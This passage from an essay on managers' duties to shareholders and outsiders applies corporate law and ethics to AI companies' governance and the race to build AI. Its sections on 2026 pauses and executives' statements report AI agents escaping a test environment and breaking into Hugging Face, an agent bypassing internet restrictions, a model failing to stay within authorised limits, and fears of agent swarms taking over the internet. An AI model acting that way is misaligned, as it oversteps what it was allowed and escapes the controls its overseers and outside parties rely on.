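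Suppose 60% of the furniture company's shareholders would give up some of their dividend for the filter. On Hart and Zingales's approach, the manager has good reason to buy it. Then house prices fall, the shareholders feel poorer, and support drops to 45%. The reason has weakened, but the children are just as ill as before. This is a serious problem if we want to know what the manager owes the families. (Mejia examined Hart and Zingales's account further in a 2024 article with Pietro Bonaldi.)

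Their approach of asking the actual shareholders is more attractive when morality leaves shareholders a choice. The company could use slower-grown oak, build the playground or pay a larger dividend, and a perfectly moral group of shareholders might choose any of these. The manager can't learn which one to pick by imagining moral shareholders, but she might by asking the real ones. She can therefore use both approaches, letting morality limit what shareholders may ask for and following their actual preferences within those limits.

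If the real shareholders want something outside the limits, the manager has to decide how to respond. Mejia notes that this raises important moral questions but sets them aside, because he thinks we first need to know what managers ought to do when nobody is pressuring them. His account implies, though, that even a unanimous instruction to leave out the filter would not give the manager permission to do so.

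The manager still owes the shareholders honesty, which counts against fitting the filter secretly and recording it in the accounts as roof repairs. Many of them may be asking for higher profits without knowing about the asthma, so she should probably begin by showing them the measurements. If they insist, she can refuse to run the spraying room without a filter and let them decide whether to replace her.

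Mejia also thinks shareholders bear the ultimate responsibility for wrongs committed on their behalf. He expects them to tell managers that their returns should come within moral limits, and to look favourably on returns that are lower because of those limits, though he does not expect the dentist to know about solvents.

The case is harder when the manager and the shareholders disagree about what morality requires. Suppose the manager of a hamburger chain becomes convinced that killing cattle is as bad as killing people. If she is right, she has discovered a nonelective obligation, and moral shareholders would want her to stop selling hamburgers. Mejia says that a manager who acts within moral constraints is not imposing her own views on shareholders. But these shareholders will think she is doing exactly that, and they could reasonably reply that they did not hire her to settle the question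 for them. She may resign or try to persuade them, but it is doubtful that she may stop the chain from selling hamburgers on her own authority.

Many cases fall between the hamburger and fumes examples, and a test that people with different moral views could all accept would help managers judge them.

### Harms that competition permits

Competition complicates any rule against harming people. Mejia thinks managers may put a rival out of business by selling a better product for less. They may also move a plant, or drop a supplier when the company changes direction.

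Mejia makes this point against Nien-hê Hsieh, who bases managers' responsibilities on a duty not to harm. Mejia objects that such a duty forbids too much, and that it also forbids too little, since a manager can wrong someone by breaking a promise without harming them. The first objection is not entirely fair, because Hsieh is concerned with treatment that wrongs people significantly, for instance by damaging their bodily integrity, and a chair maker who loses a customer to a better chair is not wronged in that way. But Hsieh still needs to explain which harms wrong people.

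Heath's market failures approach offers an explanation. He argues that we let companies pursue profit because competitive markets are comparatively good at reaching efficient results. A result is Pareto-efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and under certain idealised conditions markets always reach such results. When those conditions fail, companies can make money in ways that defeat the purpose of having a market. Regulators try to prevent this, but they are slow and the law is imprecise, so some of these opportunities remain. Heath holds that "the ethical firm does not seek to profit from market failure."

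Suppose the company sells 100,000 chairs a year for $100 each, and each costs $90 to make without the filter. A typical customer would have paid up to $105, so the company gains $10 from each sale and the customer gains $5. If economists put the cost of the children's illness at $2 million a year, or $20 a chair, then each sale leaves the company, the customer and the families $5 worse off in total, even though the company and the customer both gain. With the filter, which costs $3 a chair, the company gains $7, the customer still gains $5 and the families lose nothing, for a total gain of $12.

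The loss to a rival is different. Suppose the customer used to pay the rival $110 for an equally good chair that cost $105 to make. When he switches, the rival loses his $5 profit, but the customer saves $10 and the furniture company makes $10. Together the three are $15 better off, which is the difference between what the two chairs cost to make. The others gain at the rival's expense, and nobody compensates him. Heath can defend this because a market in which companies had to protect their rivals from such losses would not produce cheaper chairs.

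Very roughly, the test is whether a company could make the same profit under the regulations we would have if regulators got everything right. Releasing the lacquer fumes fails the test, because it harms the families without compensating them. So does the pollution in Ecuador, if Arnold's account is correct. Under the test, companies should also compete only on price and quality, reduce the advantage they have from knowing more than the people they deal with, and not lobby against rules designed to correct market failures.

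Heath's slogan needs some qualification. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which is a market failure, but we allow it so that people will pay for research. A new company that enters an industry because prices are too high profits from weak competition, but its entry helps to strengthen competition.

von Kriegstein accepts most of this but thinks Heath begins with the wrong people. If we organise a football tournament to entertain a crowd, the players have to try to win, and the match will probably be duller if they try to be entertaining instead. Similarly, managers have to look after their own companies for competition to work, so it is strange to say that their professional role commits them to the efficiency of the whole market. The shareholders are the ones who are pursuing their interests in the market, and von Kriegstein argues that the obligation not to exploit its failures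 falls on them first. Managers then inherit it through the nemo dat principle.

He allows that the principle has exceptions. For example, I may not handle certain toxic chemicals myself, but I may hire an expert to do it. I had to keep away because I would have endangered other people, and the expert's skill removes that danger. The factory manager would have a similar defence if she knew how to spray lacquer without harming anybody, but her skill is in selling chairs, which doesn't make the spraying safer.

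This change affects how a manager can defend polluting. On Heath's view, she can claim that she was torn between two duties and chose loyalty to the shareholders. On von Kriegstein's view she cannot, because the shareholders were themselves forbidden to profit from the pollution, and a loyal agent does not morally compromise the people she serves. Mejia agrees that we should start with the shareholders' obligations, though he would add that some of them stay with the shareholders.

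One can still doubt that inefficiency is what makes the fumes wrong. Suppose a more profitable factory's chairs are worth making even after we subtract $2 million for the neighbours' illness, and a filter would cost $3 million. A regulator who considered only total costs and benefits would not require the filter. Heath's appeal to uncompensated costs suggests that the company should at least pay the families. But a parent may refuse to accept any sum in exchange for her daughter's health, and the company would then be imposing the illness on the girl even if it paid. Mejia allows for this kind of objection, since he treats Heath's account as only one way to specify the shareholders' obligations and mentions critics who think that justice or other duties can take priority over efficiency.

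## What the law and company charters require of managers

The factory manager would be mostly wrong to say that the law forbids her to fit the filter. She might concede that a decent owner would fit it, but argue that the law obliges her to put the shareholders first, and that she would break it by spending $300,000 of their money on the neighbours. If she were right, she would have to choose between breaking the law and injuring the children, and we might partly excuse her for obeying. To see why she is mostly wrong, suppose she fits the filter and a shareholder sues the company's directors for approving it.

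### A lawsuit over the filter

Loewenstein and Geyer explain in *Shareholder Primacy and the Moral Obligation of Directors* that, under the business judgment rule, American courts do not review directors' business decisions unless the directors had a conflict of interest or utterly failed to inform themselves. The shareholder has to prove the conflict or the failure, and judges almost never overrule a decision that had some rational basis.

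The directors could say that the filter protects the company from lawsuits, or that the town will be friendlier when they want to build a warehouse. A purely strategic manager would calculate the chance of a lawsuit, but the court would not require the directors to do so. They would win if they had rationally believed that the filter was good for the company, even if they turned out to be wrong.

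For example, by the 1960s, 19 of the 20 major league baseball teams played some of their games at night, but Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs, refused to put lights in the stadium. A shareholder called Shlensky sued. He said that night games would bring in more money and that Wrigley cared more about keeping baseball a daytime sport and sparing the neighbourhood than about revenue. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968. The judges thought a director might well consider the effect on the neighbours, and that a decline in the neighbourhood could hurt the team in the long run, though they did not ask Wrigley to prove that it would.

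The rule does not protect every decision. If the manager bought the filter from her husband at twice the market price, the court would examine the purchase much more closely. Directors also have less freedom when they sell the company. In its 1986 *Revlon* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell control must try to get shareholders the best price. For example, they could not accept $90 million in cash over $100 million in cash just because the lower bidder promised to look after the neighbours.

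One might object that the rule shows only what courts will punish. A conscientious manager wants to know what the law requires of her, and she may feel uneasy about giving a business reason for a filter when her real reason for wanting it is that the children are ill. So we should look at what happens when managers openly say that they are not trying to make money for shareholders.

### Cheap cars and free advertisements

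In 1916 Henry Ford stopped the large special dividends his company had been paying, although it had a surplus of more than $100 million. He planned to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he talked about spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" (quoted in Loewenstein and Geyer) and ordered a dividend of about $19 million.

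The judges also let Ford build his plant, because they did not consider themselves business experts, and they did not stop him from cutting his prices. They objected to his keeping so much of the shareholders' money when he had no adequate business reason for it. (As he owned 58% of the shares, he received about $11 million of the dividend himself.)

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the most important American court for company law, decided a similar case in 2010. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran craigslist, a website of mostly free advertisements, and wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned 28% of the company and had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster wanted to protect craigslist's culture from eBay after their deaths, so they adopted measures that made eBay's shares harder to sell and reduced its stake. In *eBay v. Newmark*, the court struck down two of these measures.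 It held that directors who choose to run a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders, and cannot openly adopt a policy of not doing so.

eBay's victory did not require craigslist to charge for its advertisements. The court also let the directors keep another measure, which meant that shareholders could replace only some of the board each year.

*eBay* is a stronger precedent than *Dodge* in the factory manager's case, because it is more recent and comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. But both cases were about benefits that managers wanted to give people, such as cheaper cars and free advertisements. Neither court considered whether directors may spend money to stop their company from injuring someone. The manager would be unwise to announce that the filter will never benefit the shareholders. She would rarely have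 reason to believe this anyway, because a company that makes children ill nearly always runs some risk of lawsuits, new regulations or angry customers.

### The limits on pursuing profit

The American Law Institute gives managers more explicit permission. Section 2.01 of its 1994 *Principles of Corporate Governance*, which Goodpaster and Holloran cited against Boatright, makes profit and shareholder gain the company's objective. But even when doing so reduces profit, the company must obey the law to the same extent as a natural person, may take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business, and may spend a reasonable amount on public welfare and charity.

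In 2022 the Institute approved a new version of its *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*. Under this version, a company's objective is to increase its economic value within the law. In states that follow the traditional approach, this is for the shareholders' benefit, although the company may consider its employees, the community, the environment and ethics in pursuing it. In states that let directors serve other groups, it can also be for those groups' benefit. The new version still permits the company to give reasonable amounts to charity even when this does not increase its value. But it treats ethics as something to consider while pursuing value for shareholders, which seems slightly less generous than the old wording. Courts are free to disagree with either version.

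Comparing the company with a natural person is close to asking what a sole owner could do. Suppose lawmakers limit the solvent in the lacquer and set a fine of $50,000 a year. The company could save $250,000 a year by breaking the law and paying the fine. Delaware courts still forbid directors to do this knowingly, and treat it as disloyalty to the company itself. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, after an explosion at its mine had killed 29 miners, the judge Leo Strine wrote that Delaware law "does not charter law breakers". So the nemo dat principle has a legal counterpart, since shareholders cannot legally permit managers to break the law for profit.

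Directors must also make a good-faith effort to find out whether the company is breaking the law. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Any damages in such a suit go to the company, not to the people it poisoned. None of these rules helps the forty families, because the law does not limit the solvent.

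### What Delaware leaves to other people

Lipton (2025) reports in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* that Delaware judges have increasingly stressed that directors serve shareholders, and have called other groups instruments for creating shareholders' wealth. Strine, who later became Delaware's chief justice, argues that directors have to serve shareholders because only shareholders hold real power over them.

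Lipton thinks this language would sound almost sociopathic out of context. She reads it as an admission that company law cannot control what companies do to outsiders, and that other laws must. Delaware, a small state that depends on income from chartering companies for the whole country, has reason to stay out of politics. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder in Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, because most of its investors also owned shares in other companies. The Delaware court dismissed his suit because directors owe shareholders a duty to increase the value of the particular company they run.

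A manager who treats Delaware law as a moral permission has misunderstood it. On Lipton's account, the judges have left the harm to the families' lungs to regulators, rather than weighing it against the dividend and deciding for the dividend. Loewenstein and Geyer would rather improve the law than rely, as Heath does, on managers' good will, but the families need someone to act before the law improves.

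The law permits the manager to fit the filter, but that doesn't show that she morally ought to, either. The law also permits her to spend $300,000 on a better car park, and that doesn't give her a duty to do so. Managers also don't always use their freedom. Loewenstein and Geyer cite a study by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita of company sales in states whose laws let directors consider other groups. The study found that managers had mostly obtained gains for shareholders and themselves.

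### Companies with a second purpose

People who want directors to be required, not just permitted, to consider others' interests can set up a public benefit corporation, which Delaware has offered since 2013. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This requirement resembles the multi-fiduciary approach, but under the statute directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or in how the company behaves. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

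If the furniture company were a listed public benefit corporation, its directors would have to consider the children's asthma. The families could still sue for the asthma itself, but they would need to buy $2 million of shares before they could sue over how the directors had weighed it. The court would accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

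OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have chosen this form. Their managers decide whether to train and release systems that could injure people who have never bought anything from them, so it matters what their directors are allowed to consider.

### OpenAI's rule about safety

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let OpenAI turn that company into a public benefit corporation, subject to conditions. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors, and the two organizations share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

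The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a provision in the new company's charter that goes well beyond balancing. On safety and security issues, the board must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". Delaware News (2025) reports that the Delaware attorney general wanted the safety mission to have primacy, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises the Delaware terms as prioritising public safety over shareholders' interests. This description is weaker, because a director who prioritises safety might still let shareholders' returns break a tie, which the provision described in the California memorandum rules out.

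An OpenAI director who voted to release a dangerous model because she thought she owed it to the shareholders would be relying on a reason that the company's charter forbids her to consider. The law requires her to disregard shareholders' returns when she decides such questions.

She might still find ways around the provision. It excludes the shareholders' financial interests but not all financial considerations, so she could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission. She could also deny that a decision is about safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, points out that the company has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

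The nonprofit has a safety and security committee that can require OpenAI to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is good evidence that the committee has some power, although Kolter did not say what the risks were or how long the delays lasted.

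A rule about what directors may consider does little good if nobody consults them, and it is less clear that they hear about problems in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about it. By September Kolter was still the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board, although the agreements required a second within a year of the restructuring.

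OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors. OpenAI then delayed its plans, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Under the California terms, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the nonprofit and the committee will survive a public offering.

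### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Like the directors of other public benefit corporations, its directors must balance investors' interests with the company's mission, which is to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They must therefore give shareholders' returns some weight when they make decisions about safety, whereas OpenAI's directors may not consider those returns in such decisions.

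But shareholders have little power to insist on this. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if someone uncommitted to its mission took over the Trust's shares.

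None of this gives outsiders a vote. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Being able to ignore investors lets founders protect other people at the investors' expense but doesn't require them to.

A prospectus can weaken the charge that managers break faith with investors, because it can warn them before they buy. In a draft prospectus described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of the shares. The final offering still raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record.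 The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50. An investor who bought shares after that warning can hardly say that Anthropic betrays her whenever it gives up some profit for safety.

An investor may not expect Anthropic to give up much, though. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318-page prospectus, but Anthropic also says that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic would slow its progress only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. Investors have agreed that the company may sacrifice their returns, and the directors decide how often it will.

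A shareholder with $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, could sue if she thought the directors had struck the wrong balance, whether by doing too little for humanity or for her. She would have to show more than that she would have decided differently.

Anthropic's contracts restrict it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The business judgment rule does not stop a supplier from suing over an unpaid bill. But at the end of September, before the offering, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the amount due within the year. The contracts may therefore make a long halt ruinous, but they did not rule out a pause of a few weeks.

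### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary business corporations with no public benefit in their charters, but their founders told investors that profit was not their only aim. In the letter accompanying Google's 2004 public offering, Larry Page and Sergey Brin said that shareholders would do better in the long run with a company that did good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2012 letter that Facebook had a social mission and made money to build better services. Both letters are vague and neither creates a legal duty, but they make it harder for managers to claim that investors were relying on them to pursue only profit.

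Founders at both companies hold special shares that give them most of the votes, so ordinary shareholders cannot easily dismiss the managers. Some Meta shareholders have wanted more protection for third parties than the managers did. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years when activist investors raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists were presumably a minority, but a manager who says she is acting for the shareholders should find out what shareholders have been asking for.

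xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way from Anthropic. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and had dropped that status by May 2024. This freed its directors from having to balance profit with a public benefit, but it did not oblige them to ignore everyone else, because Nevada lets the directors of any corporation consider the interests of the community and society. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June in an offering that, The Straits Times says, concentrated power with Musk. So if xAI's managers neglect the public, the company's legal form is not a very good excuse.

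### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several of these companies stopped or delayed work they expected to be profitable. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

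OpenAI also gave up its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its use of some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

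OpenAI has a special rule about safety and Anthropic has to balance profit with its mission, so Meta's delay is the best evidence about ordinary company law. A Meta shareholder who objected to the delay would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, knew too little or had no rational basis for waiting. She would probably fail, since a company that releases an insecure model may face lawsuits and lose customers.

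For the same reason, we can learn little from the pauses about how much profit managers may give up for other people's sake. A company whose agents have just broken into another company's servers has selfish reasons to stop and find out why. Shelving a finished model is probably more expensive than pausing training for two weeks, but it too may have seemed more profitable in the long run. We would learn more if a company gave up billions of dollars to prevent a harm that nobody could trace to it.

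The business judgment rule also protects directors who decide not to wait. If Meta's directors had read the same safety tests and released the model for a rational business reason, without breaking any law, a shareholder who sued them would probably have lost too.

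## Whether duties to investors can justify racing to build AI

An AI company is racing if it develops or releases more capable AI faster than it thinks best for safety, to keep up with or beat its rivals. An executive who moves quickly because he sincerely thinks it is safe may be making a terrible mistake, but he isn't racing. An executive who races is more like the furniture factory's manager, who left out the filter even though he had read the measurements.

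Critics often say that investors drive the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the Wharton professor David Hsu says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race although it admits that capability could outpace safety. These are claims about what motivates the companies. A duty to investors could justify racing only if it gave executives a good reason to race, so we should first ask whether executives have offered that duty as a reason.

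### What executives have said about pace

The heads of the leading AI companies seldom claim in public that a duty to investors permits a company to endanger other people, and none of them claims this in the statements described below.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to discussing the question, but he treats commercial pressure as part of the problem. In January 2026 he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", as Quartz reported. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make AI's dangers worse, and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He had become convinced that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm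 of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

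Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, and Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as another supporter. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

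Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He wrote that every lab has both "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without asking anyone else to wait. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him as calling the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". He thinks customers will avoid AI that doesn't do what they want, and that companies will have to pay for any harm they cause. If he is right, the interests of shareholders and outsiders mostly coincide, and he doesn't need to claim that a duty to shareholders overrides duties to outsiders. A year earlier, he said on the podcast Access that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk than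 being late to superintelligence, which suggests that he didn't see himself mainly as the guardian of his shareholders' savings.

The closest thing to an appeal to investors is in Anthropic's prospectus. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and notes that Anthropic also expected them to reduce revenue. But companies have to use a prospectus to warn investors about what might lose them money. A furniture company could tell its investors that a filter costs $300,000 without suggesting that the expense is a reason to leave the filter out.

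Perhaps executives make the argument more freely in private, where they don't have to defend it to the people who might be harmed. It is a familiar defence in other industries and the one critics expect from AI companies, so it is worth examining whether it succeeds.

### A pledge that depended on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts this as abandoning its commitments to slow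 down or stop on its own.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that it can't make safe enough. In one case its nearest rival is nine months behind, and in the other, two weeks. The old promise required a pause in both cases, but the new policy does not require one in the second. The model is just as dangerous either way, so the difference must lie in what a pause would achieve or what Anthropic would lose by pausing.

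If Anthropic made the change because it thought a less careful rival would take the lead, its reason had nothing to do with investors. But investors would also like the new condition, because they lose less money from a pause when no rival is close. So we can't tell from the condition alone which reason Anthropic had.

Anthropic did later slow down without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that it would put off training its next model from November to January, or longer if its safety work was not ready. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than any particular incident, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. That is a good reason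 to want evaluators inside the company, but it doesn't show that the delay wasn't real. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and companies can be sued for what they say in a prospectus.

### How dangerous executives think AI is

Some of the people building AI have warned that it could be catastrophic. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that the chance of annihilation was about 20%. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

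Researchers outside the companies have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

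These are guesses, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on. They also concern AI as a whole, and no company is responsible for all of it. Amodei's figure is about things going badly, which might include disasters most people would survive.

Amodei's more recent statements give no figure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small". This is compatible with his 25% figure if he thinks people may well make the wrong choices. But an executive who holds both views can't cite the lower risk to defend a wrong choice, because that risk depends on people making the right ones.

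### The argument from investors' returns

The argument from a duty to investors has three premises:

1. Managers owe it to investors to increase their returns.
2. Racing will increase those returns.
3. That duty permits managers to impose the resulting risk on people outside the company.

If all three are true, managers may race.

The first premise is roughly true of an ordinary corporation such as Meta. It is less true of Anthropic, which has to balance returns with its mission, and false of safety decisions at OpenAI, whose charter forbids directors from considering shareholders' returns in those decisions. But suppose all AI companies were ordinary corporations.

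The second premise is plausible for a single company. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months as a result. Customers who would have paid for the best model had time to find another. But many investors own shares in several AI companies. A pension fund with equal stakes in two of them gains nothing when one takes $10 billion of profit from the other, unless the race also makes the market bigger. Amodei argues that if everyone slowed down together, companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial advantage. So investors as a group may gain much less from a race than the winner's shareholders do.

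Returns are also a strange way to measure the danger. In his post on the prospectus, thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarks that the two will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Suppose racing would raise a company's value from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion but add a 2% chance that everyone dies. The company's expected value would still be $1.47 trillion, so its investors seem to do very well. The 2% chance reduces their expected wealth by $30 billion, while the expected number of deaths is 160 million out of 8 billion people. A manager who looked only at returns would count each death as a loss of less than $200.

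This shows that the second premise can be true even of an appalling plan, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the third.

Suppose one woman owns an entire AI company and runs it herself. On the permission reading of the nemo dat principle, if she may not impose the risk of racing to build AI on everyone else, no manager gets permission to impose it by acting for her or for a million shareholders. If she may impose it, a manager can defend the risk the same way she would, and his duty to investors adds nothing to that defense.

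This doesn't show that racing to build AI is wrong, but an executive who has relied on his duty to investors to justify it must now ask whether anyone may do it.

The answer isn't obvious, but the number of people at risk is a reason for concern. A new AI model with a 1 in 800 million chance of killing 8 billion people would have the same expected death toll as a year of running the dangerous furnace. The executives' estimates of the risk from AI as a whole are more than ten million times higher than that chance. But most people might benefit from AI, whereas the furnace's neighbours got nothing from it.

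Someone who agrees with Boatright that managers get their role from lawmakers might look to lawmakers for permission to race. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. But rejecting a slowdown falls far short of licensing a particular danger. Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk, and they can't consent for everyone else.

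An executive who wants to race therefore needs a defence other than a duty to investors. There are at least four, and a sole owner could offer any of them, so the nemo dat principle neither supports nor defeats them.

### A worse rival would win

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are competing to build the most powerful AI. If the careful company withdraws, the careless one will win, and there will be a 10% chance that everyone dies. If the careful company stays, the chance is 8%. By staying, it saves 160 million lives on average. Someone who refused to take part because he wanted to avoid doing wrong himself would seem to care more about his own innocence than about those people.

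Amodei makes a version of this argument. He thinks that a company that builds AI carefully can make the total risk lower than it would have been without the company, and that letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first would be a disaster. He also describes a "race to the top", and says he isn't simply trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take much more interest in the practice.

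The main objection is that joining a race speeds it up. Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. In our example, if the careful company's presence makes everybody hurry and this adds 3 percentage points to the risk, the total rises to 11%, and the world would be better off without the company. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't be sure which is larger.

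The history of the industry is a reason to worry. OpenAI's founders feared what Google might do with AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. Each group may have been right about its rival, but every new company gave the others another competitor to keep up with. Many companies can also sincerely believe they are more careful than the rest, but they can't all be right.

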